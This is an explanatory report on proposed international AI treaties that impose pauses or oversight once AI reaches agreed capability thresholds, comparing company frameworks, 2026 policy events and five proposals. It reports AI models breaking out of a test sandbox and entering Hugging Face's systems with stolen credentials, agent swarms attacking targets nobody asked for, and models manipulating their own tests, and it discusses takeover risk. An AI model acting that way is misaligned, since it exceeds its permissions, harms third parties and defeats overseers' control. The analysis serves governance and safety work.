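# International AI agreements that take effect at agreed capability thresholds

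## What is a conditional AI agreement, and where did the idea come from?

A conditional AI agreement is a treaty that lets states keep developing artificial intelligence until AI systems reach an agreed level of capability, then requires them to slow down, pause or accept strict oversight. Such agreements have been proposed, but as of December 2026 no states have signed one, though the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems, have begun an official dialogue on advanced AI.

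The capability that proposals name most often in 2026 is *automated AI research*, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems. Each generation could build the next one faster, until people could no longer understand or control the results. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement.

### How such an agreement would work

In an invented example, two rival states sign a treaty on 1 January. From that day each must declare every data centre that holds more than 10,000 AI chips, and must let a joint team of testers examine its companies' best models four times a year. The testers give each model 200 jobs drawn from real AI research, such as finding out why a training run failed. Each job would take a skilled engineer about a week. Companies in both states may otherwise build what they like. The best model completes 70 of the jobs in March, 104 in June and 131 in September. In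 December one state's newest model completes 163, which is above the treaty's threshold of 160. A council with three members from each side then has thirty days to confirm the result. Once it does, neither state may allow a training run of more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. This pause ends after a year unless the council renews it.

Any agreement of this kind needs the same parts. The test score is the *indicator*, the quantity that the parties use to judge how far AI has come. The *trigger* is the condition that switches the restrictions on, here a score of 160. The *capability threshold* is the point that the drafters care about, here the point at which AI can do most AI research. Nobody can observe that point directly, so 160 is a guess at where it lies. The council's ruling is the *determination*, the formal decision that the trigger condition has been met. The agreement needs a ruling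 as well as a score because the state that is ahead may dispute the score, and because both sides need a date on which their duties change.

Declaring chips and admitting testers are *standing obligations*, which apply from the first day. The pause is a *triggered obligation*, which begins only after the determination and binds both states, even though only one of them built the model that crossed the threshold. *Verification* is how each state checks whether the other is hiding a model that would score above 160 and, later, whether it is training in secret during the pause. The agreement also needs a rule for when the restrictions end. In the invented treaty they lapse by default, which favours whichever state wants to resume training. A pause that lasted until both states agreed to lift it would favour the more cautious one.

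Some technical terms recur in every proposal. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. "Most capable" is awkward to write into law, so legislators tend to use compute as a stand-in. California's 2025 law SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations. A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the best out of it. The invented treaty uses a capability evaluation to decide when the pause begins and training compute to define what the pause forbids.

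### Triggers, limits and release clauses

Treaties also contain numbers and conditions that serve other purposes, and people call most of them "thresholds" too. The score of 160 in the invented treaty is a trigger in the strict sense, because restrictions take effect when a model reaches it.

A fixed limit is in force from the start. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, forbids underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Despite the treaty's name, 150 kilotons is the maximum yield it allows, and none of its restrictions take effect only when someone reaches that yield.

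A condition for entry into force determines whether a treaty becomes binding at all. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and it has never entered into force because some of them have not. This condition depends on which states have ratified the treaty, not on how dangerous the technology has become.

Unlike a trigger, a release clause loosens restrictions when a condition is met. For example, the London Naval Treaty of 1930 allowed a party to exceed its agreed warship tonnage if it judged that new construction by a country outside the treaty threatened its security.

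Some AI proposals are easy to misread because the same figure can be either a trigger or a fixed limit, and a state could accept one but refuse the other. "Pause at 10²⁷ FLOP" is a trigger if the first training run of that size, anywhere, obliges every party to stop. It is a fixed limit if no party may ever start such a run.

### The idea began with companies

AI companies adopted conditional commitments before there was much discussion of using them between states. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to specified capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within nine months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Holden Karnofsky described the general approach, which he called *if-then commitments*, in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie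 Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He had helped develop the idea in 2023 and had encouraged companies to adopt it, so the paper is a work of advocacy, though much of it is about what makes the idea hard to carry out.

Under an if-then commitment, if an AI model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay release or further development until it does. In Karnofsky's worked example, the "if" is a *tripwire capability*, the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, well enough that a terrorist group would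 be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even store the model.

Karnofsky saw the main attraction as political. People who expect the capability within a year and people who expect it never can accept the same commitment, the first group because they expect it to take effect soon and the second because they expect it to require little of them beyond some testing. The same argument appears in almost every later proposal for states.

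Testing for the tripwire is where most of the trouble lies. The ideal experiment would take people with no special expertise, give half of them the model and the other half only textbooks and search engines, and see how many in each group built a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, for the obvious reason. Karnofsky lists substitutes in falling order of realism and cost:

- laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps of weapons production but use a harmless stand-in;
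- trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future model over a chat link, to find out at which steps advice matters most;
- sets of questions that are strictly easier than the real task.

Most testing in 2024 was of the last, cheapest kind. A model that fails an easy test probably cannot do the harder task, but passing is only weak evidence that it can. Results can also mislead in both directions, since testers may fail to draw out an ability that the model has, and a model may have memorised answers that it could not have worked out. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, meaning that the developer acts when tests suggest the capability is near, before it is clearly present. The equivalent between states is the *safety margin*, the distance between the trigger and the danger it is meant to prevent.

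The three leading companies applied this scheme differently in their 2024 texts, according to the Carnegie paper. OpenAI graded its models from "low" to "critical" in four areas of risk. It would release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and would stop developing any that reached "critical". Anthropic defined AI safety levels modeled on the rules for handling dangerous microbes, and committed to pausing whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Google DeepMind named critical capability levels but left itself free to decide case by case which safeguards each required.

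### Where company frameworks stand now

The companies have since revised those texts, and the changes have not always made them firmer. OpenAI's April 2025 version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI was being candid about the weakness of a promise that binds only one competitor.

Another weakness emerged in the summer of 2026, when outsiders could not tell whether the condition for OpenAI's pledge to pause had been met, because only OpenAI was in a position to rule on it. On 21 July the company disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment while taking a cybersecurity test. To get the answers, they had reached the open internet through a previously unknown software flaw and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.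 *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several outside experts believed the episode might have crossed the "critical" line in OpenAI's own policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed this. It had shut down and encrypted the more capable of the two models, an unreleased research system, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach had forced a pause in training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the terms of the invented treaty, OpenAI had an indicator and a trigger but no independent determination.

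On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that the companies were to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Each developer still judges whether it has reached its own thresholds, as Anthropic did in November when it declared that it had met one.

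### From companies to states

A company's if-then commitment applies to a model it built, which it must guard better or hold back while its rivals carry on. This is tolerable when the safeguards are a small burden. But when the commitment requires a long pause, a company that keeps its word loses ground to those that made no promise. By Nolan's account, this is why the industry appealed to Washington in July. The companies wanted a neutral body that could verify a slowdown and hold all of them to the same rules at the same time.

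The same problem arises between countries. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, or the other way round, the country that slowed down gives up an advantage. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, concludes that governments should stop trying to negotiate how fast AI may advance and instead negotiate when to slow or stop it. Wagman is a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. Under this proposal, the two governments would agree in advance on early warning signs, including rapid growth in the share of AI research done by AI itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their own tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. If the signs showed AI approaching a dangerous capability faster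 than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before anyone had built a system with that capability.

Wagman argues that rivals might accept this because they need to agree on very little. Washington and Beijing will not settle their differences over surveillance, censorship or military use, but neither gains from losing control of a system that copies itself or evades oversight. This seems right, but it shows only that the two states share an interest in avoiding that outcome, not that they would interpret the same warning sign in the same way when one of them was ahead. Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible, and asks only that cheating be likely enough to be detected, and its consequences serious enough, that each state is better off complying.

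### The position at the end of 2026

Within a few months, a coordinated slowdown went from a fringe idea to a central topic in the AI industry. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still asking for a domestic law modelled on aviation safety. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted outside testers to examine every model above a set level of training compute and the government to have the power to block any that posed unacceptable risks. He thought stronger measures could wait until AI resembled nuclear material more than aircraft.

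On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". *Pacing* here means deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable AI, by any method. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The statement argues that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them. It does not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of the signatories do not want a pause but want to have the option. The statement therefore asks for the tools a conditional agreement would need, but does not specify what condition would trigger a slowdown.

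Some who answered it tried to fill in the blank. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in August, found good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much weaker evidence about how much that would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It recommended that pacing, if it became necessary, begin with stated thresholds for when automated research is likely to pose severe risks, and that governments change companies' incentives once AI passed one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, urged the US government to use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them.

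In mid-September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow down for two reasons. First, AI progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and Amodei feared that a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Amodei thought that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers from the weak models of that time, but that an extra year or two now would be well spent.

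The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

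None of the steps Amodei lists names a capability level at which new duties begin. The limits in the second step are closer to a speed limit than to a trigger. Amodei also distinguishes pacing from halting. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but proposed US legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The best-known advocate of pacing inside the industry therefore rejects a general pause, which many conditional proposals would require once the trigger is met.

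Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay, but Dave Karpf did not. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that an unrestrained race is dangerous but asked why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. His suspicion is fair, and it applies more strongly to a capability trigger than to most rules, because whoever is ahead when the restrictions begin may stay ahead for as long as they last.

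Governments also acted, but went less far. After a three-day summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced on 25 September a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that both governments had confirmed the channel, but otherwise found no major breakthroughs.

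The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls the guardrails "minimum" rather than "joint" and also gives no details. It adds that Washington had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump publicly warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

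The most specific result came a day later, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how that would work. Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement is a fixed limit on how armed forces use AI. It would apply from the start, at any level of capability, and would not restrict the development of more capable systems.

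None of this includes an agreed trigger. The two governments have not announced an indicator, a capability threshold, a body to decide whether it has been reached, or any duty that would follow from that decision. They have a channel for warning each other, but no settled understanding of what would call for a warning.

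## What do the main proposals say should happen at the threshold?

People outside government have proposed several agreements of this kind, in formats ranging from a magazine column to a scenario with more than a dozen supplements. Five questions help to compare them: what the parties would measure, what level would trigger the agreed duties, who would decide that AI had reached it, what states or companies would then have to do or stop doing, and when those duties would end.

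### Thresholds counted in computing power

Most drafters since 2023 have chosen training compute as the indicator. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed their proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that they chose it mainly because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and because computing runs on physical chips that governments can find and count.

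The proposals differ widely on how much compute should trigger regulation. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would begin regulating at 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge at 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵. Domestic rules have mostly set higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, required reports above 10²⁶, and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 used the same figure.

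In practice these numbers are very far apart. Eight chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach 10²¹ FLOP in less than four days. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would take 25 seconds to reach 10²¹, seven hours to reach 10²⁴, three days to reach 10²⁵ and a month to reach 10²⁶. A treaty with the lowest figure would cover the work of a university laboratory, while one with the highest would cover only companies that can afford very large clusters.

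Some drafts have more than one threshold. Under Bilge's treaty, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train one above 2.5 × 10²⁵. These figures are fixed limits, not triggers. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe similar steps in terms of risk. Above a "tolerable" level, only a joint laboratory could develop a model, and above an "unacceptable" level, nobody could develop one until adequate controls existed. The drafters expect to revise any compute figure, because better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less compute. Miotti and Wasil would hold a review in Geneva at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, think revisions might be needed every couple of months.

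### Audits first, then a pause if the risk is too high

Scholefield and colleagues end their review by proposing their own plan, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It has two stages, and only the second depends on a judgement of danger.

Stage one begins when a developer's model exceeds a set amount of training compute. The developer can continue training but comes under audit, even if everyone believes the model is harmless. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States, Japan and elsewhere, examine the model at intervals during its development. They get more access than an ordinary user, including access to some or all of the model's inner workings. Accredited private firms can check how well the developer protects the model from theft and whether it manages risk properly. Cloud companies must identify their customers and report how much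 computing power each one uses.

The treaty does not set a figure for this threshold. The institutes would choose the figure, revise it and decide which compute counts towards it. Researchers disagree about whether to count only the main training run or also the compute used to refine the model and run it afterwards. If only the main run counted, a developer could stay below the threshold by moving work to the later steps.

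Stage two begins if the institutes conclude that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether through loss of control, another malfunction or deliberate misuse. The signatory states must then make sure that the model's development pauses. The compute threshold only determines which models the institutes examine, so a model could exceed it many times over without being paused.

The provisions don't make clear whether the developer must show that a model's risk is acceptable or the institutes must show that it isn't. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that the developer must persuade them. But the duty to pause arises only if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on them. An institute that has finished its tests and still does not know could read the treaty either way. This may well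 be the usual case, since the British institute has cautioned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that the institutes could resolve this by demanding a *safety case*, a structured argument from the developer that the risk is below a stated number. They point to the US nuclear regulator's goal for reactors, which is a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year.

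The pause also covers less than the one in the invented treaty, where a single model's score stopped large training runs in both states. This pause stops only the model that the institutes judged too dangerous, so a rival with a slightly weaker model may continue. The Existential Risk Observatory, the nonprofit where two of the treaty's three drafters work, had outlined a broader version in late 2024. Under it, all signatories would have halted potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. The 2025 version is easier to accept, but it has the same weakness as companies' own if-then commitments. It does apply to military as well as civilian models and makes no exception for an international laboratory.

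### Warning signs instead of a number

Two governments that distrust each other can still count the same chips and get the same total. In her September plan, Wagman gives up some of that precision to track the danger more directly. Her list of warning signs includes the share of AI research that AI does, attempts to manipulate tests, jumps in computing power, sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and development practices that make it much harder for people to see what increasingly autonomous systems are doing.

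This last sign is unusual because it concerns how a company builds its models rather than what the models can do. A company might trigger it by training a model to reason in a form that people cannot read, even if the model became no more capable. The company could avoid it by not training models this way, so it is one of the few warning signs that a developer fully controls.

The restrictions would begin only if safeguards were falling behind capabilities, so no single sign would be enough to start them. For example, if models became much better at helping to design pathogens, the two governments might let development continue if companies that sell synthetic DNA had become equally good at spotting dangerous orders. Otherwise, they would slow it. States could therefore delay a pause by improving their safeguards, which is a good incentive. But they would have to measure progress in both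 capabilities and safeguards, and there is no common unit for comparing them.

Wagman thinks that slowing or stopping only specified steps is more realistic than a permanent speed limit on AI. That depends on which steps are specified. By late 2026, a ban on letting AI systems run their own training experiments would be a heavy burden on the leading companies, while a ban on copying a model to outside servers would affect them little. In a column in May, Wagman (2026) called on governments and international organisations to convene a process for writing binding commitments. She wanted it to include people who had built the systems and experts in coordinating parties that do not trust one another.

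### An emergency deal before recursive self-improvement

A treaty on either of these models would take years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect. "The Scramble", a post published in September 2026, expects that governments will not have that long. It expects the moment to look more like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy and about fifteen advisers had thirteen days and poor information.

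The plan begins when an alarmed US president calls an emergency meeting. Over the next two to four weeks, the government persuades the leading American companies to sign a voluntary charter that sets out what they will not do and how they will check one another. It also negotiates an interim deal with China, meant to gain about three months. That deal would place strict requirements on data centres above a certain size, to delay the training of any model capable of recursive self-improvement. It would rely on inspectors, satellites and spies to check compliance, because officials already trust those methods.

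Both governments would use those months to work on a durable deal with better verification and more countries. Congress might also be involved by then. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything, would come later still, if people wanted it and had found a safe way to build it.

The capability threshold here is recursive self-improvement, and the restrictions are supposed to take effect shortly before it. The post provides no indicator for this. It leaves the president's advisers to work out how anyone would know that the condition had been met, what would end the slowdown, and who would approve ending it. Until they do, the restrictions would start when the president became alarmed. This may be how it would happen, but it gives the other side no basis for planning. A leader might become alarmed too late or for some unrelated reason, and Beijing could not tell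 from outside whether the American worry was sincere.

The three-month limit has a similar weakness. If the lasting deal is not ready in time, both governments must either extend a makeshift arrangement or let it lapse when the danger is greater than it was at the start. The author recognizes that those who gain from resuming development, or from never resuming it, might take control of the decision.

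### Pause, resume, then pause again

The most detailed plan is *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes year by year how the United States and China might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its recommended course, Plan A, is a proposal rather than a forecast, although *AI 2040* is meant to predict what would follow if governments adopted it.

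In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* timeline, the two countries agree in 2029 to stop racing. Each declares its computing infrastructure, and all new training runs then pause while the two sides negotiate. Training resumes under joint rules. Developers must publish their AI research, which lets each government see and object to what the other side's companies are doing, and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

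In the next stage of the scenario, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, companies train stronger models from the early 2030s, up to a capability ceiling, in data centres that both countries monitor. The article's author, Scott Alexander, supports the plan and wrote some of the scenario's text. Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they pause again, when AI is roughly as able as the most gifted people. Large numbers of these systems, held in secure data centres, then work on *alignment*, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Around 2040, if researchers are very sure they have solved it, governments give AI the final say over a few matters, such as the use of nuclear weapons, and the move to superintelligence follows.

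Plan A therefore contains two kinds of restriction. The moving ceiling is a limit that applies throughout the deal and rises over time. The pause in the mid-2030s is closer to a triggered obligation, because it begins when AI reaches a certain ability. But the two states have not agreed in advance on a trigger for the deal itself. As in "The Scramble", it starts because leaders are frightened, in this case by a series of shocks from new models.

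In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in the week after the July letter from AI company employees, the same authors are confident that aggressive pacing would be good from roughly the point they call *Automated Coder*, when a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than do without AI. In August their median dates for that point ran from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should start immediately. Some thought that would be clearly good and others thought it neutral or only slightly good, but all wanted the government to try out a moderate version straight away.

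The Automated Coder milestone is easy to picture but hard to test for, because no company will ever have to make the choice that defines it. The proposal is to track capabilities with a combined score from many benchmarks, including private ones that companies cannot train for. It also includes a warning that AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time people agree it has reached this one, a risk that applies to every trigger in this section.

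They wrote the pacing proposals for the United States alone, but think an international version would be broadly similar. They describe four options, and expect governments to begin with the simplest:

- Stop improving frontier models for a while, for example by requiring companies to spend all their computing on serving customers. This is a stopgap.
- Divide up each company's computing. In their example, at least 70% serves outside customers and at least 25% goes to safety research that the company must publish, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
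- Let companies use only older models to do AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Set a maximum level of risk for each company, which outside assessors estimate in advance.

The authors think the last option, an agreement with China, would be best if governments could carry it out well. As an illustration, they suppose that racing ahead would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that the United States acting alone could reduce this to about 40%. With three leading companies, the 40% figure works out to about a 1% risk per company per month. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. An agreement with China could aim for a much lower risk because it would cover every leading developer and might last for years or decades. It would also be harder to set up, and if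 the two governments had not prepared, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time.

### A ban that does not wait

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, want restrictions to apply from the day an agreement takes effect, with no capability trigger. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, for a coalition led by the United States and China, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of training above 10²² FLOP. It would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. People could continue to use existing AI systems. The limit on training is one hundredth of California's SB 53 threshold for a frontier model, so the ban would stop the leading companies' next models immediately.

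MIRI argues against waiting for a threshold because nobody can say which training run will produce a system that people cannot control, or be sure of noticing afterwards. A trigger set just short of the danger may therefore turn out to be beyond it. Delay would also make the agreement less effective. MIRI believes its limits would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted them in 2025, but that advances in AI or in training methods could undermine them, because a developer that needs fewer chips to train a dangerous model is much harder to find.

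Those who prefer a trigger reply first that no government is willing to stop now. MIRI's drafters agree that the political will does not yet exist. "The Scramble" argues that a pause at any time from 2022 to 2025 would have been a mistake, since people benefited from the AI of those years and researchers learned from working with it, but that the time to stop is now getting close.

The AI Futures Project instead objects that a long halt would probably collapse before anyone had made good use of it. Astral Codex Ten gives arms control as a precedent. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, while the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for decades before they lapsed. Each side might also hide some chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would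 need more than a decade to become decisive. On this view, governments should use the years they have to build better AI under supervision and put it to work on safety, because if they only wait, the race may resume with the safety problem still unsolved.

The case for Plan A over a long halt depends on guesses about how long a deal would last and whether more capable AI would do more to solve the alignment problem than to cause a disaster. The AI Futures Project is not sure of either. It included a long halt, called Plan S, among its alternatives, and told a reader who pressed it that Plan S was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A.

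The same exchange included a disagreement about Plan A's requirement that research be published. The reader argued that open publication has driven most technical progress, and that someone would probably discover and publish a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which controlling large data centres would no longer help. The reader wanted to keep AI research secret and have American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know of any such discovery, and either could use it without the other finding out. The AI Futures Project answered that secrecy would leave the public less able to judge the risks. None of them has a good remedy for a discovery that makes large data centres unnecessary, which would weaken every proposal in this section.

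MIRI has the stronger argument about ignorance. None of the proposals for a trigger shows how the parties could be sure of stopping in time, and the AI Futures Project makes much the same point when it worries about late agreement on Automated Coder. But an immediate ban needs governments to act before most of them believe in the danger, and so far they have not done so.

### Which questions remain open

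| Proposal | Indicator | Level | Who decides | What follows | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Training compute, then audit results | No compute figure; "unacceptable" risk for the pause | AI safety institutes | Audits, then a pause on the model concerned | No rule |
| Agreed warning signs | Several signs of rising capability or falling oversight | Danger approaching faster than safeguards | Governments agree on the signs in advance | Specified steps slow or pause | By implication, when safeguards catch up |
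| "The Scramble" | None yet | Shortly before recursive self-improvement | The US president, then both governments | Strict requirements on large data centres | A durable deal replaces it after about three months |
| Plan A | Measured capability | A rising ceiling, then AI at the level of top human experts | Both governments together | A pause, supervised training, then another pause | Around 2040, if researchers have solved alignment |
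| MIRI's draft | Training compute | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring above 10²² | No ruling needed to start | Ban on larger training runs and some research | When development can proceed safely |

All five plans depend on the United States and China taking part, and on each being able to see some of what happens in the other's data centres. All would act before AI becomes uncontrollable, and none would take away the AI people already use. The drafters largely agree on the standing obligations, but their plans differ, and have gaps, about the point at which AI development stops.

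The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has the clearest decision-maker, but no compute figure and no rule for lifting a pause. Wagman's warning signs have no numbers, so two governments could agree on the whole list and still disagree about whether any sign had appeared. "The Scramble" is specific about timing but has no indicator. Plan A is weakest on who decides. The two governments can raise the ceiling only jointly, but the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for making such decisions.

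MIRI's draft has the fewest gaps at the start, since compute figures and a date are enough to begin a ban, and a technical body could revise the figures later. Deciding when to end the ban is harder, because it is to last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk. The parties would then have to judge whether a system that nobody has built yet would be safe, which is the same question a trigger raises at the beginning.

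## Why agree now to restrictions that begin later?

Experts disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive. Supporters of conditional agreements argue that if restrictions begin at a level of capability, states can sign without first agreeing on a date. They also argue that states give up little until AI reaches that level, and that states accept a rule more easily while they cannot tell which of them it will hurt. Each of these three claims has a weakness.

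### How far apart the forecasts are

Several forecasters moved their dates much earlier in late 2026. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's new view in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All six now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

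Lifland and colleagues were most influenced by an estimate from METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. They calculate that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also shortened his forecast. He had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (*Paul Christiano*,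 Patel, 2026). In a simple forecast cited by IFP, METR projects that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. The AI Futures Project's date is thirteen years earlier, but it is for a different event. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil and the AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo both estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Their views are closer than their dates suggest, but a government could still reasonably stop AI development now if it accepted Kokotajlo's estimate and continue if it accepted Erdil's.

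A treaty that began on a fixed date would have to choose between forecasts of AI progress, and the date would soon look wrong. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If the treaty took effect at a capability threshold instead, the parties would not need to renegotiate the date whenever experts revised their forecasts.

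But this only helps people who disagree about *when* AI will reach the trigger. Erdil's main doubt is about what would happen next. He is not convinced that AI researchers working with a fixed supply of chips could improve AI by many orders of magnitude before the gains ran out. IFP also thinks it possible that fully automated research would merely keep progress on its current trend. Someone who holds that view and expects automated research soon would see the agreement as a large sacrifice, because they would expect the restrictions to begin soon and for no good reason.

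A different kind of rule might suit such a sceptic better, for example the AI Futures Project's nine-month delay before companies can use a new model for AI research. If AI is improving slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, so the rule barely slows research. It would slow research much more if progress became explosive. People who doubt that this will happen can therefore accept the rule without changing their minds.

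### What waiting saves and what it risks

In a hypothetical example, a state can choose between an immediate cap on AI development and a conditional agreement that imposes the same cap when AI reaches the trigger. Dangerous capability will arrive in 2, 8 or 20 years, and each date is equally likely. The state loses one unit of benefits for each year the cap is in force. Under the immediate cap, it would lose 2, 8 or 20 units before dangerous capability arrived, an average of 10. After that, its losses would be the same under either agreement, so the state can expect to avoid losing 10 units by choosing the conditional one.

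Waiting also brings a risk. The parties may fail to notice that AI has reached the trigger, or argue about it for too long, or refuse to stop. Let *q* be the extra chance, caused by waiting, that the restrictions fail to bind when the parties need them, and let *H* be the cost of that failure in the same units. The conditional agreement is the better choice only when

*q* × *H* < 10.

If failure would mean a loss of 100 units, the state should wait only if waiting raises the chance of failure by less than 10 percentage points. If the loss would be 1,000 units, the limit is 1 percentage point.

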